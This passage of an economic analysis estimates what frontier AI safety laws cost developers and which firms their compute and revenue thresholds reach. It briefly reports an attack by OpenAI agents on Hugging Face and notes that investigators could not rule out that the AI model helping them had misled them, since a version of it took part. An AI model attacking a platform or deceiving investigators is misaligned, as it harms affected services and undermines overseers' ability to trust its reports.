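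A fall in exports to one country also overstates the loss of income, because exporters can sell elsewhere. If an exporter loses $10 million of sales in the United States but sells the same fish in China for 10% less, it loses $1 million. Vietnamese catfish exporters had this option. Towers reports that their exports to China grew by 76% in the year FSIS took over American inspection. A small grower with a single buyer and a perishable crop may have nowhere else to sell.

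Workers can gain under stricter standards even when small farms lose. In *Trade, Standards, and Poverty* (2009), Maertens and Swinnen used surveys of companies and rural households to study Senegal's vegetable exports. Exports to Europe grew quickly despite tightening standards. Exporters bought less from small farmers under contract and grew more on their own large estates, where they can more easily control how workers handle pesticides and wash produce.

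Poor households still benefited, but through wages instead of crop sales. The poorest gained more from estate jobs than from contract farming because the jobs required no land. The farmers who lost their contracts did not necessarily get those jobs, and labourers have less say over their work than contract farmers do. A study that counted only farmers would have missed the wage gains and found that stricter standards hurt the rural poor. Export figures alone would not have shown the farmers' losses.

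## What frontier AI rules require and what compliance costs

Economists measured the cost of the American meat rule by asking plants what they had spent, but frontier AI developers have had little time to incur compliance costs. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the most demanding duty in Illinois, a yearly audit, starts in 2028. The texts of the laws still show what most of the costs will depend on, even where nobody has published figures.

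### The duties

The three states' laws follow the same pattern, and the full duties apply only to developers that build very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies sell the same models everywhere, so *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three laws a de facto national standard. The European column in the table covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which carry the heaviest duties under Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act. The last column is only a proposal, which Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, addressed mainly to the US federal government.

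| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act | Proposal: Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025 | – |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Assess and reduce risks | Publish, follow, certify yearly |
| Capability tests | As the framework sets out | As the framework sets out | As the framework sets out | Evaluate the model, including adversarial tests | Test for four kinds of risk |
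| Model report | By the day of release | By the day of release | By the day of release | Technical documents; summary of training data | At release of a more capable model; risk report every six months |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay | Within 15 days |
| Security | Describe how the company protects model weights | Same | Same | Protect the model and its infrastructure | Run a security programme with regular break-in tests |
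| Outside evaluation | Disclose any | Disclose any | Yearly compliance audit | None in the Act itself | Regular independent review |
| Waiting period | None | None | None | None | None |

All three states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also wants a national standard and has endorsed the shared state template as its foundation, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A federal law on that model would keep most of the duties in the state columns. Members of Congress have proposed bills that go further, with independent audits and evaluations before release, but none had become law by late November 2026 (Tam, *United States*). The state laws may also change, as KPMG (2026) warns that some of them could face challenges under a federal executive order.

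### What each duty costs

For AI developers, it helps to add to the earlier cost formula a part that grows with the number of models:

yearly cost = F + n × M + v × S

F is the cost per company, M the cost per model, n the number of models released in a year, v the cost per dollar of sales and S yearly sales.

Writing a safety framework is part of F. The developer must cover ten subjects in the framework, including how it recognises a dangerous model and when it brings in outsiders, and must review the framework every year. Four specialists working only on the framework, at an invented figure of $400,000 a year each, would cost $1.6 million a year.

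Following the framework can cost far more than writing it. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, so every promise in the framework becomes a legal duty. But developers choose what to promise, so they partly set their own compliance costs. A company that commits to three months of tests before each release takes on a much larger cost than one that commits to "appropriate" tests. A careful developer may therefore end up with stricter duties than a careless one.

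Capability tests are mainly a per-model cost. A developer needs computing time, staff and often outside specialists, for example to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Substantially modified versions add to this cost, because the state laws require a new report for each one. Developers often publish the test results but rarely say what the tests cost.

The model report also adds a small cost for each model. Developers below the revenue limit must give only basic facts such as the release date, the languages and the intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. New York's regulator wants these summaries every quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so their cost is per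 company.

Investigating an incident can be expensive, though reporting one takes little more than a date and a short description. When the non-profit evaluator METR investigated an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). An AI model read more than 70,000 messages between about 1,200 agents, which works out at nearly $6 per message. The $400,000 excludes the investigators' wages and is based on the price customers pay for credits, which is probably more than the computing cost OpenAI. None of the state laws requires an outside inquiry on this scale, so the figure is an example of what a serious investigation can cost, not an estimate of the cost of the reporting duty.

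Security is mostly a fixed cost for each company, because a stolen model can do the same damage however few customers the company has. The state laws require developers to describe how they protect model weights and to follow that description. Anthropic's proposal would require developers to protect the whole development environment against both insiders and outsiders, and to have the defences tested regularly through attempted break-ins. The cost would depend mainly on which attackers the defences have to stop, since keeping out a foreign intelligence service costs far more than keeping out ordinary criminals.

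The main cost that grows with use is monitoring running models. TNW mentions in passing that OpenAI uses 20% of its computing power to monitor its own systems. At that rate, a developer with an annual computing bill of $1 billion would spend $200 million a year on monitoring, probably more than it spends on all its safety documents. The state laws do not set a level of monitoring, although a developer might commit to one in its framework.

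Outside evaluations can require very different amounts of work. An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from before the bill's final passage, requires a yearly audit of whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses the company's internal controls, but does not have to test the models. Such an audit might take a small team a few weeks. Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator would examine the models and publish its own view of the risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

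New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that California does not. Each developer pays a "pro rata" share, but neither law specifies how to calculate it. If an office costs $10 million a year and ten developers split the bill equally, each pays $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million and 0.0015% for one with $65 billion. If the office divided the bill by revenue, every developer would pay the same percentage. Meat inspection involves the same choice, between a flat fee and a charge per animal.

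### The 17% and €400,000 figures

The EU AI Act may add up to 17% to development costs, and bringing some systems and models into compliance may cost up to €400,000, according to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025). Both estimates recur in discussions of AI regulation. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) repeats them but describes the 17% as a share of an AI system's "total expense". If that includes running the system as well as building it, the 17% represents a larger sum.

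The estimates in both papers come from other publications. Marino and Lane take the 17% from a 2021 publication by Laurer and colleagues and the €400,000 from a 2024 one by Koh and colleagues. The 2021 draft of the AI Act mainly covered high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Laurer and colleagues could not have estimated the cost of the European duties in the table, because lawmakers added those duties, which apply to general-purpose models, later. Marino and Lane apply the €400,000 to "some types of AI systems", so it is a cost per system and gives little indication of a developer's total cost.

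The figures also appear to come from projects much smaller than a frontier model. The two estimates agree if a system costs about €2.4 million to develop, since 17% of that is €400,000. For a model that costs €1 billion to develop, 17% would be €170 million, or 425 times the other estimate, so the two figures cannot both apply to frontier AI.

Both are also upper limits. A firm that already documents and tests its software would pay less, and the typical cost may be far below the maximum.

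### Official American estimates

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, collected official cost estimates for three sets of American rules. Two come from California, where economists estimated the cost of new privacy rules on risk assessments and automated decisions. The third is a rule the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to it every quarter. Rinehart also prompted ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer and estimate how many hours compliance would take.

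| Rule | Firms covered | Official estimate per firm, first year | AI models' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, risk assessments | 13,082 to 52,326 | 120 hours, $6,768 | 90 to 580 hours |
| California, automated decisions | 13,082 to 52,326 | 240 to 360 hours, $21,874 to $32,810 | 80 to 730 hours |
| Commerce Department, quarterly reports | Up to 15 | 333 hours | 280 to 1,140 hours |

The Californian rules apply to ordinary businesses that handle personal data, including shops and banks, so they are a poor guide to the cost of testing a frontier model. They do show how much the total cost depends on the number of firms that must comply. Risk assessments cost $89 million in the first year if a quarter of the businesses under the privacy law have to do them, and $354 million if all do.

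The Commerce estimate covers the right companies but only one duty, reporting. The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year in total and to apply to between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart divided the hours by 15 to get 333 hours per company, which is the lowest possible figure. With only five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each. Industry groups objected that 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of a company that lets shops accept cryptocurrency put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. For 333 hours of work, that would be at least $1,700 an hour, so she must have had much more work in mind or been guessing.

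Rinehart himself calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". He cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 official estimates of paperwork. Agencies had not converted hours into dollars in 76 of them. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on an analyst's personal judgement, and nobody checked the estimates once firms had started to comply.

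His own ten-year totals need the same caution. They are ten times as high as the official estimates he starts from imply, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. He puts the cost of the risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion and that of the rules on automated decisions at $18 billion to $28 billion. The official estimates for risk assessments are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million a year after that. For automated decisions, they are $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million a year after that. At his interest rate of 2%, these come to about $0.45 billion to $0.7 billion for risk assessments and $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion for automated decisions.

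The AI models' answers are weak evidence too, because the models have never filled in the form and their estimates are guesses, like the officials'. Rinehart reads the answers as a sign that officials underestimate costs, and all three models did give higher figures than the officials for work after the first year of the Californian rules. For the Commerce rule, however, one model's first-year estimate was below the official figure, one was slightly above it and one was more than three times as high.

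### A $50 million programme

No published figure covers the cost of all the duties, so we assume that a full compliance programme costs $50 million a year.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $500 million | 10% |
| $5 billion | 1% |
| $65 billion | 0.08% |

The table treats the whole cost as fixed, which overstates the gap if larger developers release more models. Suppose the $50 million consists of $30 million for the company and $4 million for each of five models. A developer with $65 billion in revenue and 20 models would then pay $110 million, or 0.17% of revenue. The smaller developer's share would still be nearly 60 times as high.

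The $50 million figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. At the $100.61 an hour that the Californian economists used for lawyers, the 333 hours in the Commerce estimate cost about $33,500, which is less than 0.01% of revenue even for a developer with revenue of $500 million. But that covers only reporting, and a developer that hires biologists, guards its model weights against spies and pays an outside evaluator will spend far more. If the programme actually cost $5 million, the smallest developers with the full duties would pay 1% of revenue, and few of them would regard that as a threat.

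Revenue may also be the wrong measure for a young developer funded by investors. Anthropic's proposal would cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, even if they earn little. If such a company had revenue of $100 million, the programme would cost 50% of its revenue but at most 5% of its research budget. The second figure is a better guide to whether the company can afford the programme.

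### A 30-day delay

None of the laws in the table makes developers wait before a release, but a future law might, and a developer's own framework can have the same effect if its tests take longer than planned. The cost of a delay is mostly lost sales, so it needs its own calculation:

cost of a 30-day delay = 30/365 × yearly revenue the new model would add × profit margin on that revenue

Suppose a new model would add 40% to a developer's revenue and half of the added revenue would be profit (both figures are invented). The delay would then cost a developer with revenue of $500 million $8.2 million, and one with $65 billion about $1.07 billion, or 1.6% of revenue in each case. Unlike the $50 million programme, a delay is not regressive if the added profit is the same share of revenue at both companies. Large developers therefore have a stronger reason to resist waiting periods than to resist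 paperwork.

The calculation assumes that the sales are permanently lost, as they would be if a newer model replaced this one on a fixed date or if customers signed up with a competitor during the delay. If the sales instead happen a month later, the developer loses only the interest on its profits. At 10% a year, that interest is a tenth of the cost above, or about $107 million for the larger company. A waiting period that applied to every developer would cost each of them less than a delay that affected only one, because customers would have no better model to switch to.

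Two further adjustments to the formula can be large. A delay adds no cost if the developer would have spent the 30 days on testing anyway. A start-up with no other product loses more than the formula's estimate, as medical device start-ups do when they wait for a certificate.

### What laboratories already do

Much of the work in the table is not new. In passing the RAISE Act, New York's legislature found that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them give enough information. The act also accepts the system card, the report that many developers already publish with a new model, as long as it contains the required information. For these companies the laws add mainly:

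- quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use
- fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, which mean that someone must always be on call
- registration, with details of who owns the company, and a share of the regulator's costs
- legal checks on public statements about safety, since false or misleading ones can bring a penalty
- in Illinois, the audit and an anonymous channel through which employees can report dangers

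If a developer already spent $42 million of the $50 million voluntarily, the new cost is $8 million. That is 1.6% of revenue for a firm with $500 million in revenue and 0.01% for one with $65 billion. A newcomer with $500 million in revenue that does none of the work yet would face the full $50 million, or 10% of its revenue.

The second and third state laws also cost less to comply with than the first. A company that can report an incident within New York's 72 hours can also meet California's 15-day deadline. The states will accept compliance with a federal standard that protects as well as their own, much as food importers accept equivalent inspection systems. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois will do so only if the federal standard requires equally rigorous audits.

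Using today's voluntary spending as the baseline can understate what a law costs. Developers may have adopted frameworks partly because they expected laws, which would make some of that spending a cost of regulation. They might also cut back on testing if a competitor pulled ahead. A law that stopped them would cost them what they would have saved by dropping tests, and most of its benefit would come from keeping those tests. If a company's budget stays the same after a law passes, the law may still have imposed either cost.

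### Automation

Marino and Lane argue that developers will eventually have to automate compliance because AI systems change too fast for people to check by hand. They describe a program in which an "Inspector" continuously compares a system with the law and a "Mechanic" fixes the problems it finds, for example by removing faulty training data. They expect this to make compliance cheaper and so help new firms enter the market. Their paper is a design for future research and does not measure any savings.

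Automating an investigation saves less than it first appears to if people have to check the AI's work. In METR's inquiry, an AI model did most of the reading, which let a few people cover 70,000 messages in six days. But Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the result a "slop-vestigation", and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them, because a version of it had taken part in the attack.

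Automation would probably also change who bears the cost. A small developer needs almost as many compliance staff as a large one, but the cost of the computing that would replace them grows with the number of models and how much they are used. Compliance would then become less regressive, even if its total cost did not fall. The exception is a developer that has to buy the checking software from a larger competitor, which can run its own at cost.

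### The supply of evaluators

A shortage of qualified evaluators could raise compliance costs. Anthropic says a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says California needs to strengthen its own system. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that even the best outside assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

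The Illinois law further limits the supply of auditors. It requires an auditor to have people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and it bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. Many people with that expertise work for the developers or may soon do so. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI.

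Timing may make the shortage of auditors worse. Every developer already above the revenue limit needs its first Illinois audit from January 2028, and a developer that crosses the limit later has 90 days before the duty begins. A company that has just crossed it may have no auditor, while its older competitors already have contracts with the few available. If scarcity raised the price of an audit from $1 million to $3 million (invented figures), the increase would be 0.4% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million and 0.003% for one with $65 billion. Long waits would do less harm than they do in the EU's medical device market, because a developer can release a model in Illinois before its auditor has finished.

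California is trying to increase the supply of evaluators it can trust. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws on AI auditors that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. Anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register from 2029, and the state will give a voluntary credential to organisations that meet higher standards. An executive order later that month brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, but having one may reduce their legal liability if a model causes harm, so demand could grow before many auditors have qualified. The registration rules may slow the growth in supply at first. For example, an auditor cannot assign anyone to a company's audit who was responsible for the work under review within the past 12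 months.

How developers pay evaluators will affect both the burden on small companies and the evaluators' independence. In the METR case, OpenAI supplied the credits for an inquiry into its own agents. Anthropic suggests using public money or a common industry fund instead, and says the government could assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random so that companies cannot choose the most lenient one. The burden on smaller developers would depend on whether all developers paid into the fund equally or in proportion to revenue, as with the states' own charges.

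## Which AI developers the rules reach

A developer pays nothing to comply with a law that does not apply to it. Whether an AI law applies depends mainly on how much computing power the developer used to train its models and how much money it earns or spends. Under these tests, one law can cover a start-up that another does not.

### Computing power and money

A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model from two numbers:

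training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) and used 37 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts) for each token. That works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek put the cost of the computing at about $5.6 million. At the same price per FLOP, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $17 million and 10^26 about $170 million, not counting wages and failed experiments.

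California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The EU AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, regardless of its developer's revenue. The developer can try to persuade the European Commission otherwise, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk.

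Anthropic's June 2026 framework combines the compute and money tests differently. It covers only developers that have a model above 10^25 FLOP and either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research and development spending above $1 billion.

The table applies each test to three invented firms.

| | Leading laboratory | Well-funded start-up | Small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10^27 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
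| Yearly revenue, all from AI | $40 billion | $60 million | $5 million |
| Yearly AI research spending | $20 billion | $400 million | $2 million |
| SB 53, basic duties | Yes | No | No |
| SB 53, heavier duties | Yes | No | No |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's framework | Yes | No | No |
| 10^25 FLOP with no money test | Yes | Yes | No |

Whether the rules apply matters most to the start-up. If it had to run the $50 million programme, compliance would cost the equivalent of 83% of its revenue, or an eighth of its research budget.

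Small changes to the start-up would change which rules cover it. If it raised its research spending to $1.2 billion, Anthropic's test would cover it but SB 53 still would not. If it instead trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, SB 53's basic duties would apply to it, but not the heavier ones. If a large corporation then bought it, the heavier duties would probably apply too, because California counts the revenue of affiliates.

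The small company adapts another developer's model instead of training its own. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in 2025, such a company generally takes on a model developer's duties only if adapting the model uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For an original trained with 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is more than 300 times what the small company uses.

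### How a fixed line drifts

The 10^25 FLOP threshold was close to the frontier when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or twice the threshold. Leading models now use roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), which is about 100 times the threshold.

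If the largest training run grows by a factor g each year, a fixed line that starts at a share s of the frontier has this share after t years:

share = s / g^t

The two figures above imply that g is about 2.9. At that rate, California's threshold, now about a tenth of the frontier, will be a hundredth of it in a little over two years.

As computing gets cheaper, the rules reach firms that are not trying to keep up with the leaders. Assuming the price of computing falls by 30% a year, a $170 million training run would cost $58 million three years later. A developer just below the threshold can stop training a little early to stay there, much as French firms stop hiring at 49 employees, but it gives up more each year by doing so.

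Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and the number has certainly grown since. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The number of firms will be much smaller, because one developer can account for ten models.

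A fixed computing threshold can catch too many firms and still miss some dangerous models. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so a dangerous model may one day fall below the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges this in its framework and suggests that a capability test may eventually make sense.

Lawmakers could set the compute threshold relative to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect such a rule to cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The start-up in the table, at 3% of the frontier, would be exempt. But if a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP can help someone make a biological weapon, it remains dangerous even if a competitor's larger training run raises the threshold above it. A relative threshold therefore suits duties to look for unknown dangers better than duties to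 guard against known ones. It also requires regulators to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret.

Legislatures have disagreed about who should change the thresholds after a periodic review. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself. An early version of SB 53 let California's Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, according to a legislative committee's analysis, *sb53 apcp analysis july 2025* (2025). By September the legislature had removed that power and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet objections, according to *sb53 apcp analysis september 2025* (2025). A state department now only recommends changes. A federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition to replace its 10^26 threshold, but Congress would have to approve it (Biometric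 Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic argued that regulators should be able to update the rules, and its later framework proposes a review at least once a year. An agency with that power could exempt a small developer by raising the threshold, or bring it under the rules by lowering the threshold. A slow legislature is also a risk. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that most of the SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill, would take effect only after 18 months. At the growth rate above, the largest training run would be almost five times larger by then.

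Capability tests measure what a model can do instead of how much computing went into it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would let a qualified agency set capability thresholds and block models that cross them without matching improvements in safety, though he does not say where to set them (Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). This is difficult for small firms because a developer has to test its model to find out whether the law covers it. If a screening test costs $1 million, requiring it of everyone would take a fifth of the small company's revenue. A compute threshold could serve as a cheap first filter. The start-up would pay for the screening test, and would owe the full $50 million only if its model proved dangerous.

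Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI companies instead of individual models. They argue that a system's risks increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, and that agencies will struggle to keep compute thresholds up to date. A draft statute by Ball includes a threshold of 25 million monthly US users, averaged over a year. This threshold would exempt almost every start-up, but a user count alone would also miss a laboratory that kept a dangerous model for its own research.

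### The dispute over the October draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. A day later David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the bill's 10^25 threshold. He wrote that some of the ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). On 30 November he added that the threshold was about 100 times below the leading models, and that richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

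Anthropic described the bill as a way to block dangerous uses of "the most powerful models", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The June framework would not apply to the start-up in the table, so the dispute depends largely on whether the draft kept the framework's financial test.

The public statements do not settle whether the draft bill keeps the money test. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the test to the June framework and lists the duties of "covered developers" under the bill without defining the term. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language, which suggests that the test survived. But he also said that the draft left out some things the company wants, and his reply to what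 he saw as the four main criticisms did not cover the bill's reach. The blogger thezvi, who reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, regards the draft as a modified version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July. If that is right, the definition of a covered developer may come from that bill instead of the framework.

The draft more likely than not kept the test, because Anthropic has repeatedly presented the bill as the framework in legal form. If so, Sacks's claim is badly exaggerated. Compared with the state laws, the draft would mainly add companies that earn or spend very large sums on AI but whose biggest models were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. One such company might be a maker of coding assistants with $600 million in revenue that trains a specialised model to avoid paying a frontier laboratory for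 one. Sacks has a point about this kind of company, since it competes with the leading developers, but it is hardly a typical start-up.

If the draft dropped the money test, Sacks is right about its reach. The law could then cover any company able to spend about $17 million on a training run, and that amount would fall every year.

Later proposals have not ended the argument. Diario TI reports that in November Amodei called for a law that applies to frontier companies and not to smaller ones, but this is a statement of intent, not a legal definition. OpenAI's plan of June 2026 would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. If the federal law kept the state thresholds, the start-up would be exempt. Hashim and colleagues describe three rival federal bills, one of which, the MONITOR Act, would require a licence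 before each release of an advanced model. The exact threshold matters even more under a licensing rule, because a start-up with one product would earn nothing from it until it received the licence.

### Duties that reach exempt start-ups

Amodei points to the $500 million thresholds in California and New York as proof that such laws can shield small developers. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute this, arguing among other things that customers and investors pass the duties on to them.

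Customers could plausibly hold smaller AI developers to the same rules as the largest. Baker Botts advises companies that buy advanced AI tools to discuss safety testing, incident reporting and security with their suppliers, because these are likely to shape future contracts. If a bank asks every AI supplier for the documents that the law requires of the largest ones, a start-up that wants the bank's business must write a safety framework, whatever its revenue. Farms exempt from the Produce Rule face the same kind of demand from supermarkets.

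Investors may ask for the same work earlier than customers do. A fund that hopes a start-up will reach $500 million in revenue wants to know that the start-up could comply by then. If a company with large revenue buys the start-up, the heavier duties might apply from the day of the sale.

Neither route necessarily imposes the full cost. A customer can ask for a summary and a security test instead of a yearly audit, and it might have asked for these without any law. No one has measured how much these routes cost exempt start-ups. Researchers could survey start-ups about which safety documents their customers required before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and compare those that sell to large businesses with those that sell to consumers.

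### Claims of regulatory capture

The accusation against Anthropic predates its bill. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said harm start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups could benefit everyone (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). In September 2026, after Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for slower progress, Sacks wrote that nothing stopped them from slowing down on their own. He also objected that the evaluators they favoured would police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier" (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026)).

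While Sacks worries that the law covers too many firms, another critic, Brivael Le Pogam of the video start-up Argil, objects to rules aimed only at frontier laboratories. He argues that such rules let those laboratories write the rules and "close the club behind them", as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. In his view, the laboratories gain influence over the regulator, which they could later use against newcomers. Raising the threshold would address Sacks's objection but not Le Pogam's.

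Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). This spending shows that Anthropic has tried hard to influence the law, but it doesn't show why, since companies that oppose regulation also lobby.

The record on SB 53 fits the capture theory poorly. Anthropic was the only major developer to support the law publicly, but other large developers should have welcomed it too if it mainly helped them against small ones. Anthropic supported it even though the legislature had raised the revenue limit fivefold, which exempted many smaller competitors.

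The theory is harder to dismiss when applied to closer competitors. A rule raises costs only for the rivals it covers. Since a mostly fixed cost is a far greater burden for a mid-sized developer than for a very large one, the largest developers would gain most from a rule that covers mid-sized ones.

The proposed speed limit raises a related suspicion about competition between developers of similar size. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable new model to build its successors. Anthropic had already postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports him as saying that "a six-week delay is very substantial" when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

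A company loses less from a delay if its competitors are delayed too, so a company that sincerely feared the technology would ask for a law, and so would one that wanted to hold back a faster competitor. Anthropic's response to a rule that would hurt it more than others would be better evidence of its motives. It could, for example, support a higher compute threshold that exempted its mid-sized competitors.

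### Foreign developers in the European Union

The EU's rules apply to any developer that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. American and Chinese developers must therefore assess and reduce the risks of any such model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, just as the French developer Mistral must.

A developer from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it offers the model there. The representative checks that the technical documents exist, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the Commission's AI Office. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the office why. The role is similar to that of the only representative for foreign chemical manufacturers, and its cost is also almost fixed. If a representative cost €60,000 a year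 (an invented figure), that would be 6% of sales for a developer with €1 million in annual EU sales, and 0.006% for one with €1 billion.

Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. None of the large Chinese developers was on the list. A developer that does not sign has the same legal duties but must find its own way to prove it meets them, which may cost more.

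Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model off the market. The Commission may never collect a fine from a company with no European office or bank account, so the power to remove its model matters more. A privacy case shows the difficulty of enforcing rules against such a company. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company claimed that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply.

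### State laws and developers abroad

US states can regulate what businesses based elsewhere sell to their residents. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a California law that sets housing standards for pigs whose meat is sold there, although most of the farms that raise them are in other states. SB 53 likewise does not limit its rules to developers with an office in California.

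Such a law is harder to enforce against developers abroad. A Californian court can hear a case only if the developer has enough connection with the state. Selling subscriptions to Californians would usually be enough, but running a website that some of them visit might not be. If the state wins, courts elsewhere in the United States will generally honour the judgment. Foreign courts do not have to, and many refuse to collect another government's penalties. A developer with no staff, property or bank account in the United States can therefore ignore a fine unless it plans to do business there later.

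This changes who bears the burden. Suppose an American and a foreign developer each have $500 million in revenue. The American developer spends $50 million, 10% of its revenue, on compliance. The foreign one does not comply and faces a 10% chance each year of having to pay a $3 million penalty, for an expected annual cost of $300,000, or 0.06% of its revenue. The gap is as large as the earlier one between American developers with $500 million and $65 billion in revenue. The American developer also cannot recover its cost by raising prices, because its foreign competitor has no such cost to recover.

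Tougher penalties would not close the gap. Making fines grow with a developer's worldwide revenue, as Anthropic's framework proposes, would give American companies a stronger reason to comply but would not affect a company that no American court can make pay. Large customers such as banks and hospitals may have more effect if they refuse to buy from developers that cannot show a safety report.

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei estimates American models lead Chinese ones by no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If each day of his proposed 60-to-90-day waiting period delayed the next American model by a day, the wait would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because developers could continue their research with older models.

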